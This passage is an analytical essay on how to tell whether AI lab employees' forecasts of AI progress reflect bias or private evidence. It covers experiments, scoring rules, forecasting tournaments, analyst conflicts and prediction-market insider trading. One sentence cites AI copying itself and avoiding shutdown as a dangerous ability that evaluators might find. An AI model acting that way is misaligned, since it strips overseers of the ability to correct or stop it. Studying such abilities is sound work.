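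LEAP comes closest to this kind of study because it already surveys the same people repeatedly. If FRI updated their affiliations and repeated a few questions every year, it could compare experts' forecasts before and after they changed jobs. The interviews by Field and colleagues don't allow this comparison for the four former lab researchers they included, since nobody recorded those researchers' forecasts while they were still employed. If 5% of LEAP's 339 experts moved into or out of a lab each year, and individual forecasts changed from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 points, the survey could detect an effect as small as about 10 points from the first year's 17 movers, and about 6 points from three years of moves.

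### Showing outsiders the confidential evidence

If lab staff expect faster progress because of what they have seen, outsiders who see the same things should come to agree with them. Researchers could test this by recruiting academics willing to sign a confidentiality agreement, recording their forecasts, and choosing half of them at random to read a file of internal evidence. The other half would read public documents of the same length, since spending a day thinking about AI may itself change people's forecasts a little.

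Suppose lab staff say 50% and all the academics start at 30%. After reading, the academics given the public file say 32% and those given the confidential file say 42%. The confidential evidence has added 10 points, which is 56% of the 18-point gap that remained between lab staff and the academics who read the public file. Because the files were assigned at random, differences in priors, shareholdings and personality can't explain the 10 points.

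The result depends heavily on who chooses what goes in the file. A company could pick its most impressive demonstrations, or leave out anything that might worry a regulator. A random sample of internal documents from a fixed period would be fairer, and so would a file chosen half by a confident employee and half by a doubtful one. The readers should probably get to use an unreleased model too, because much of what convinces insiders may come from working with it.

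If the academics don't change their forecasts at all after reading the file, it may have contained nothing important, or they may be too stubborn to learn from it. Adding some short-term questions would show which. Academics who become much better at predicting the next model's test scores, but don't change their dates for AGI, have learned from the file and decided that it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive.

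Evidence that changes experts' minds is persuasive but may still be misleading. The same striking demonstration could mislead both lab staff and outsiders. The experiment can measure how much of the gap between their forecasts the evidence explains, but judging which forecast was better requires waiting for the outcome.

#### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outsiders had little opportunity to see such evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They could therefore miss problems that arose earlier in development, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack. (Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had a stake in the argument.)

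In September 2026 several frontier companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no stake in the company they assess, and hopes to close the gap between their understanding and the company's. It won't publish all the underlying evidence, because some could help criminals or competitors, but METR will publish its assessments.

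These arrangements are meant to assess risk, but they would also suit a study of forecasts. METR agrees with Anthropic about acceleration, which already looks like a case of outsiders being persuaded by private evidence. The case would be stronger if each evaluator recorded a forecast before getting access and updated it every month, while colleagues without access answered the same questions.

Evaluators' start dates could be assigned at random, so that everyone still joins a lab. If 40 people are due to join various labs over a year, a lottery could decide which 20 start in January and which 20 in July. The July group would serve as the comparison until it starts. If changes in individual forecasts varied as much as in the LEAP example, this design would detect an effect of about 13 points. The test would be crude, but better than any that exists.

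This works only if evaluators have real access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. If an evaluator in a forecasting study saw only part of a lab's evidence and remained sceptical, we would learn little about whether the rest would have changed their view.

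Labs may also object that if twenty professors read a secret file and their forecasts jump, the jump itself reveals something about the file. This could move a publicly traded company's share price, so the researchers might have to hold back the results for six months or a year.

#### Disagreement that survives shared evidence

When outsiders who have read everything still disagree with lab staff, that doesn't prove the staff are biased, because people can share evidence, listen carefully to each other and still hold very different views. A good example is *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024. In it, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks of 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants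 were AI specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 31 | 80 |
| Median estimate at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate at the end | 20% | 0.12% |

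Many participants said that even these small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The two groups also gave similar odds that by 2100 AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. But their median dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were far apart, at 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

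The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. They traced much of the rest to broad assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried participants thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

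Personal stakes may have contributed to the gap between the groups' estimates. One reader commented that people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates. But the superforecasters, who had the least at stake, hardly changed their estimates, so ordinary stubbornness about large questions seems to be enough to sustain a gap.

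FRI's project was an extreme case, because the organisers chose people who disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents report more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of these scholars said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% found the question too complicated for either answer. The participants in FRI's project also had no confidential evidence to share. Evidence might do more to settle arguments about acceleration. In METR's pilot study, experts and superforecasters almost agreed when given a hypothetical result from month-long research projects.

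### Named, anonymous and hidden answers

None of the designs so far checks whether people say what they believe. A simple test is to tell half the respondents, chosen at random, that their names will appear beside their answers, and promise the other half anonymity. The percentages here are invented:

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 50% | 44% |
| Academics | 30% | 36% |
| Gap | 20 points | 8 points |

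In this example, 12 of the 20 points disappear when respondents are anonymous. Lab staff were exaggerating in public, perhaps to please their employers, and academics were understating their beliefs, perhaps to avoid ridicule. The remaining 8 points look sincere, but we can't tell from anonymous answers what causes them. Ito's exporters leaned towards a weaker yen even though they were never publicly identified.

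If named and anonymous answers don't differ, everyone may be answering honestly, or respondents may not trust the promise of anonymity. They know that a lab's management could identify many of them in minutes if the survey asks for employer, team, job title and age.

A list experiment gives stronger protection. Each person sees a list of statements and reports only how many of them they agree with. Half the people, chosen at random, get four harmless statements, such as "I prefer to work in the morning". The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My company exaggerates how much AI speeds up our research". The share who agree with the sensitive statement is then

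$$\text{share} = \text{average count with five statements} - \text{average count with four}$$

Suppose staff are randomly split into two groups and report only how many statements they agree with. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell who they are unless someone agrees with all five statements or none, so the harmless statements should be chosen so that few people would accept or reject all of them. If only 10% agree with the sensitive statement when asked directly under their own names, about 20% of staff are hiding their opinion. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they judge the others.

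The protection makes the estimate much less precise. With a standard deviation of 1 in the counts and 200 people in each half, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Asking all 400 directly would reduce the margin to less than 5 points. Getting the list's margin down to 6 points would take around 2,000 people in each half, or 4,000 in total, which is over three times the number who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

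No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to give named or anonymous forecasts, or to have run a list experiment with lab staff. The letter let people sign anonymously, but because signers chose whether to give their names, those who stayed anonymous may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

### Sample sizes and disclosure questions

The table gives the approximate number of people each design needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 or 5 percentage points. As before, the assumed standard deviation is 25 points for individual forecasts and 15 for changes in one person's forecast. It is also 15 for differences between one person's answers about two labs.

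| Design | People needed for 10 points | For 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Own lab and a rival | 9 at each lab | 36 at each lab |
| Access and shares | 49 in each of four cells | 196 in each of four cells |
| Job changes, with many stayers for comparison | 18 movers | 71 movers |
| Confidential or public file | 36 in each half | 142 in each half |
| Named or anonymous | 98 in each half | 392 in each half |
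| List experiment | 1,568 in each half | 6,272 in each half |

Designs that compare each person's answers with their own other answers need far fewer people, because they remove the large differences between individuals. Asking staff at two labs about both labs needs the fewest, and a research group could do it next month. But nine people are too few to represent a lab, even if the sample-size calculation says they are enough to detect an effect.

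Recruitment would be the main obstacle for the rest. If only 3.5% of lab staff accepted, as with industry experts in LEAP, researchers would have to invite 5,600 of them to get 196 respondents. The labs could raise that rate by encouraging staff to take part, as long as no lab saw individual answers.

None of the designs that depend on shares or access will work unless respondents reveal more than their job title. A usable survey should ask:

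- who employs them now, who employed them over the past five years, and when they moved;
- who provides more than a tenth of their income or research money;
- whether they hold shares or options in any AI company or chip maker, roughly how many years' salary these are worth, and when they can sell;
- whether they would lose money if AI progressed faster than expected;
- which unreleased models or internal results they have seen, and how recently;
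- whether they needed permission to answer, and whether a contract limits what they can say.

Evaluators should answer the same questions, because owning no shares doesn't make someone independent. Anthropic pays Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the lab. An Accenture consultant and a METR researcher may both count as having access without shares, but the consultant's employer has more to lose if it displeases Anthropic.

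Researchers should probably ask for forecasts before asking about money, since people who have just added up their shares may forecast differently. Broad ranges would be precise enough for the amounts. Researchers should store the financial answers separately from names and publish results only for groups of perhaps 20 or more. Otherwise, the people with the most to disclose will be the first to drop out.

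## What forecasting tournaments and prediction markets can show

A forecasting tournament compares experts' predictions with what later happens, so unlike a survey, it can show which group was more accurate and in which direction each group tends to err. Organizers can also pay for accuracy, which gives lab employees and academics the same reason to say what they believe. Both advantages depend on questions that can be settled within a few years, which rules out most questions about AGI.

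### How scoring rewards honesty

Many tournaments use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but reports $q$. They expect to pay $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$:

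$$E[\text{penalty}] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the penalty for uncertainty, which no report can reduce. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when $q = p$. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 if they report 30% and 0.25 if they report 50%, so exaggerating adds 0.04. If a tournament pays $1,000 for each point of Brier score, the exaggeration costs the forecaster an expected $40.

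In an anonymous survey, where exaggeration earns nothing, $40 may be enough to encourage honest answers. It is too little for a public forecast by someone with a large shareholding. An employee with $2 million in shares gains $2,000 if the price rises 0.1%, and the tournament would have to pay $50,000 a point to offset that gain. A professor who fears ridicule may also be willing to lose $40 to avoid it.

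Small exaggerations cost even less, because the penalty grows with the square of their size. If each percentage point of exaggeration is worth $2 to a forecaster and each point of score is worth $1,000, the forecaster does best by exaggerating by 10 percentage points, which brings in $20 and costs $10. A proper scoring rule therefore limits exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it when the forecaster has something to gain elsewhere.

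The way a tournament awards its prize money also affects the forecasts people submit. If only the most accurate of 300 contestants wins a prize, a cautious forecast will rarely win, so contestants have a better chance if they give extreme answers. Even a perfect payment scheme would only get people to report what they sincerely believe, including beliefs that a stake has already biased.

### Telling bias from information

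Once questions have resolved, errors can help to separate the explanations. If lab employees' forecasts are too high by about the same amount on question after question, they are biased. If their forecasts improve a prediction that already uses the outsiders' forecasts, they have information that outsiders lack or haven't used. A regression can test for both at once. Let $y_k$ be the outcome of question $k$, $o_k$ the outsiders' forecast and $l_k$ the lab employees' forecast:

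$$y_k - o_k = a + b\,(l_k - o_k) + \varepsilon_k$$

The left side is how far the outsiders' forecasts missed. The coefficient $b$ measures how well the lab employees' disagreement with the outsiders predicted that miss. If $b = 0$, the disagreement did not help predict it. If $b = 1$, the best forecast is the lab forecast corrected by the constant $a$, with no weight on the outsiders. If outsiders are right on average, a negative $a$ and a positive $b$ mean that lab forecasts are too high on average.

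The invented scores below come from a group that is both biased and informed.

| Test | Outsiders' forecast | Lab employees' forecast | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| C | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| D | 75% | 70% | 60% |

Both groups miss by 10 points on average, so they would tie in a simple ranking. But the lab employees are 10 points too high every time, while the outsiders are too low on two tests and too high on the other two. The regression gives $a = -10$ and $b = 1$. If outsiders forecast 50% and lab employees forecast 70% on a new test, the best forecast is 50 − 10 + 20 = 60%. If the lab employees had just added about 10 points to the outsiders' forecasts, with some random variation, $b$ would be close to zero.

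Each coefficient could have several causes. Owning company shares, social pressure and labs' hiring of optimists can all produce the same constant error. A positive $b$ could mean that lab employees have private evidence, or that they are better at interpreting public evidence. One could check which explanation fits better by adding the forecasts of equally specialised academics to the regression.

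Bias is also easier to detect from a forecaster's average error than from their average score. If someone always says 50% about events that happen 30% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting this from the average error requires about 40 independent questions. Comparing their Brier score with an honest forecaster's would require about 165.

#### One fast year

Questions about AI are far from independent. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science in the same month, and every optimist will then look well informed. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions carry about as much information about the average error as

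$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 questions are worth about three. A thousand would still be worth only slightly more than three, so adding more benchmarks from the same year hardly helps.

The regression can account for this with a separate constant for each year. An optimist who adds 20 points to every forecast then gets no credit for a fast year, because the constant absorbs those points. Lab employees get credit only if they predicted which tests would improve most. But each year's constant combines their bias with that year's surprises, so measuring the bias requires several years of data, preferably including a slow year.

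### What happened with stock analysts

Economists have tested the same explanations on stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and advise investors on what to buy. Many work for banks that earn fees from the companies the analysts rate, for example by arranging the sale of their shares to investors. Like lab employees, these analysts may know more than outsiders, and their employers gain when people are optimistic.

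Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that had just gone public. In the month after analysts were first allowed to comment, those at the lead underwriter made 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The stocks they recommended then did worse than those recommended by the other analysts, which suggests that the extra recommendations did not come from better information.

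The bias depended on the kind of statement. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, found that underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and growth forecasts than other analysts, but that their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. Companies report their earnings regularly, which soon exposes an inflated forecast, but there is no set date for checking a recommendation.

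*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) compared analysts' stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts to separate sincere optimism from deliberate distortion. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should overrate the stock and overestimate the earnings. One who distorts on purpose may praise the stock but keep the earnings forecast low, which also pleases the company because a low forecast is easy to beat. The second pattern was common, and more so among analysts with stronger conflicts of interest.

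The same test would work for AI experts who make both public claims and scored forecasts. If a lab employee writes that an intelligence explosion has begun but forecasts only modest benchmark scores for next year, the public claim deserves less weight. Someone who is equally bullish in both is probably sincere but could still be wrong.

In 2002 and 2003, American regulators made banks separate their analysts from the business of winning fees, which gave economists something close to an experiment. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that business ties between a bank and a company no longer predicted optimistic recommendations after the change, although affiliated analysts were still reluctant to make negative ones. The analysts still worked at banks with access to the companies, so private information can't easily explain why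 the gap in optimistic recommendations closed.

Biased analysts can still know a lot. In *Do Non-Investment Bank Analysts Make Better Earnings Forecasts?*, Jacob, Rock and Weber (2008) found that analysts at investment banks forecast short-term earnings more accurately than those at independent firms. But researchers can check earnings forecasts against many thousands of company results, whereas they can check AI forecasts against only a few dozen outcomes, most of them related to one another.

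### The record on AI

The largest set of resolved forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions in 2022 about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of the AI questions. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts.

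| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That may reflect real knowledge, but all four questions concern the same few years of fast progress in language models, and three involve mathematics or tests that include it. Anyone who expected faster progress, for any reason, would have done better.

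Climate technology is a useful check because progress there was slower than expected. The experts were again more optimistic than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists are usually optimistic about technology, and that optimism happened to be more accurate for AI.

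Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. A test of lab employees' knowledge should therefore compare their forecasts with the extended trend as well as with outsiders' forecasts, because employees who only extended the trend could otherwise appear to have inside information.

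Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups. In a comparison by employer, the median of 300 outsiders will tend to be more accurate than the median of 20 lab employees simply because more individual errors cancel out. A fair comparison would use repeated random samples of 20 outsiders.

#### LEAP's forecasts so far

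The experts on the LEAP panel have also tended to underestimate AI on the benchmarks where one can already compare their forecasts with results.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | Probably passed by September 2026 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

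The FrontierMath question covers the benchmark's three easier tiers, on which the best model had scored 19% when the survey began. A quarter of the experts expected the best score to be 60% or less by the end of 2030. But QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, so it has very likely passed 75% on the easier tiers.

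In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. Under Murphy and colleagues' published rules, FRI should try to have models tested on the original version if the problems change. Some correct answers could then count as wrong in the official result, which would lower the scores of forecasters who didn't predict the test's errors.

GPT-5.2 soon reached the score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the superforecasters expected much more, predicting at least 60% by that date. Their forecasts look more accurate than the median so far, but the evidence comes from the same burst of progress as the other two results.

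The median superforecaster predicted that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public predicted 3. The best model had managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months, the record would reach almost 7 hours by the end of December. The survey closed on 11 May, so the last people to answer could have seen METR's result. Researchers should score early and late answers separately, or they may mistake knowledge of the published result for inside knowledge.

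We can't tell from this whether lab employees were more accurate than academics, because nobody has published LEAP's accuracy by employer. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare types of expert as questions resolve, and expect much better evidence in 2027 and 2030. Even then, staff of the leading companies may be hard to evaluate, because the panel included only 20 of them and some panellists skip questions on which they have inside information.

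#### From short questions to long ones

Accuracy over a few years may also be a weak predictor of who is right in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Murphy and colleagues found something similar among 832 members of the public whose accuracy they knew from 24 earlier questions on subjects such as the weather and share prices. The more accurate half predicted less AI progress than the other half in 28% of forecasts and more in 22%, with no clear difference in the rest.

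The tournament will provide another test in 2030, when it resolves a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have been closer, but a single yes-or-no outcome can't show whether they knew more or were just more willing to believe it would happen.

### Scoring questions that will not resolve soon

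Tournament organizers can't pay forecasters in 2026 for being right about 2060, so researchers have tried scoring them in other ways, such as against other people's answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) call such measures "intersubjective" and list them among five ways of finding skilled forecasters when outcomes are years away.

One such method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Two groups of good forecasters answer the same question without talking to each other, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. If you know only that the other group is careful and well informed, your best guess at its answer is probably your own best estimate of the truth. On questions that did resolve, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid for predicting the outcome.

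The Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. The psychologist Dražen Prelec introduced it in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{information score for answer } k = \log \frac{\text{share who gave answer } k}{\text{average predicted share for answer } k}$$

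The average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose 40% of academics say that AI will do most AI research by 2035, but on average they predicted that 25% would. Those who said yes score $\log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$, and those who said no score $\log(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$.

This scoring method encourages honesty because people use their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects automation by 2035 will usually think that this view is more common than other people realise, and so will expect a sincere "yes" to score well. The method could be useful where academics hide their beliefs for fear of ridicule, because it gives high scores to views that many hold but few express.

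#### Predicting the panel

LEAP scores some of its questions against what its own panellists say later. One of these questions produced the 23% figure for rapid progress that FRI at first reported as a probability.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, the blogger titotal showed that early versions of the LEAP report mixed up three questions. Respondents estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress, but a footnote described their answers as the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, and the main text reported them as the probability of rapid progress itself.

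An example adapted from titotal's shows how much this matters. A respondent thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will call it rapid, and if it doesn't, 20% will do so anyway. The expected share is

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

LEAP uses squared errors, so the best answer is 36%. With absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, because the forecaster should choose the more likely of the two results. Neither number matches the 23% the respondent believes, and few people will work this out during a survey. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

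FRI defended the question's design on the grounds that experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the survey's leaders, added that a stubborn expert who will always call progress "rapid" can still usefully predict what everyone else will say. Titotal agreed that scoreable questions are valuable, but wanted LEAP to also ask directly for the probability of each scenario. The direct question would suit a study of affiliation much better, because we can infer an employee's own view from their guess about the panel only if we know what they think of the other panellists.

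#### When everyone shares the bias

These methods can't detect an error that everyone makes. Suppose all lab employees believe an event has a 30% chance, say 50% in public and expect their colleagues to say 50% in the survey. If the survey scores each employee against the group's median, reporting 50% brings no penalty, while honestly reporting 30% brings a penalty of 0.04 points. At $1,000 a point, the same $40 penalty as before now falls on the honest employee.

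The truth serum has a similar weakness. If almost everybody gives the convenient answer and expects everybody else to do the same, the predicted and actual shares match and everyone scores about zero. If the whole group sincerely believes something false, the results look the same as if the group were right.

Scoring lab employees against outsiders' forecasts instead gives them an incentive to leave out private evidence. Suppose an employee has seen good evidence for 50% and knows that the superforecasters, who haven't seen it, will say 30%. The employee then scores best by reporting 30%. Reciprocal scoring against the employee's own group preserves a shared bias, so only outcomes can show whether employees differ from outsiders because of bias or private evidence.

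### What prediction markets add

Prediction markets pay out on outcomes, and the stakes can be much larger than in a survey. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. An employee who believes 50% can spend $10,000 on such contracts and expect a profit of about $6,700. Someone who says 50% in public but believes 30% has no reason to buy. If a group of employees keeps making money, it almost certainly has information that the price didn't reflect, which is also what a positive $b$ in the regression shows.

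OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* adds that a search of Polymarket's public records flagged 77 suspicious positions since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486.

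That pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI employees placed the bets. The accounts could belong to friends of employees, to people who heard a rumour, or to one person with several accounts. Anyone who searches old trades for unusually successful accounts will also find some that succeeded by luck.

In another case, American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, in May 2026 over bets on which people Google users had searched for most in 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million in seven weeks and made about $1.2 million, using an internal tool marked "Google Confidential". The complaints describe his predictions as almost perfect, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets*.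 His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

The bets were about search rankings, so they provide no evidence about AI progress, but they show how wrong a market price can be. Fortune (2026) reports that Spagnuolo allegedly bet on the singer d4vd to be the most-searched person when the market put the chance near zero. If the allegation is true, someone with access to the answer was trading while the public price was still badly wrong. A low price therefore doesn't rule out that insiders know better, because they may have too little money to move it or may buy slowly to keep it low.

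#### What the price leaves out

Prices reveal very little about who believes what. Polymarket's trades are public, but traders use pseudonyms, so a researcher can't sort them by employer. *ForesightFlow* (2026) argues that the features that make these markets good at gathering information, such as easy access and pseudonyms, also make it easy to trade on secrets. Suspected insider trading extends well beyond technology companies. In the hours before Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, six new accounts bought contracts for as little as ten cents and made about $1.2 million, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026).

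Traders can also have reasons to bet against their own beliefs. A lab employee whose wealth is mostly in company shares might buy contracts that pay if AI progress stalls, as insurance. That pushes the price towards slow progress even if the employee expects fast progress. A company could also bet on its own next success to make it look more likely, although other traders would then profit by betting against it.

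Prices are least useful for distant events. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and money in a savings account earns 5% a year. A contract that pays $1 at the end of the ten years is then worth

$$\frac{0.50}{1.05^{10}} \approx 0.31$$

dollars today. A reader who took the 31 cents as a probability would be 19 points too low, unless the market pays interest on the money that traders tie up. Insiders with a real advantage will also prefer questions that settle soon. The known and suspected trades around AI companies fit this, since they concern launches and announcements a few hours or weeks away.

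Prediction market prices may reflect less inside information in future. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi have encouraged people with inside knowledge to trade because it provides a "signal". But the recent prosecutions rest on the theory that people may not profit from secrets they learned in a position of trust. Mondaq warns that private companies, as well as publicly traded ones, should take note. If the threat of prosecution deters insiders, prices will start to resemble a survey of outsiders with money at stake.

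#### Markets inside companies

A company can avoid some of these problems by running a market for its own staff. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed firm. The market prices were more accurate than the forecasts of the firms' own experts, with mean squared errors up to 25% lower. At Google, the prices also overstated the chances of outcomes that were good for the company. So the employees as a group were both informed and biased, much like the lab employees in the invented table of test scores.

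In Google's prediction market, more experienced traders tended to bet against the optimism, and the errors shrank over time. An AI lab could run a similar market on its own benchmark scores and release dates, with small prizes and an outside organisation keeping the records. Unlike Polymarket, the organisation would know each trader's team and shareholdings. It could then check whether employees with more shares made more optimistic bets and lost money on them.
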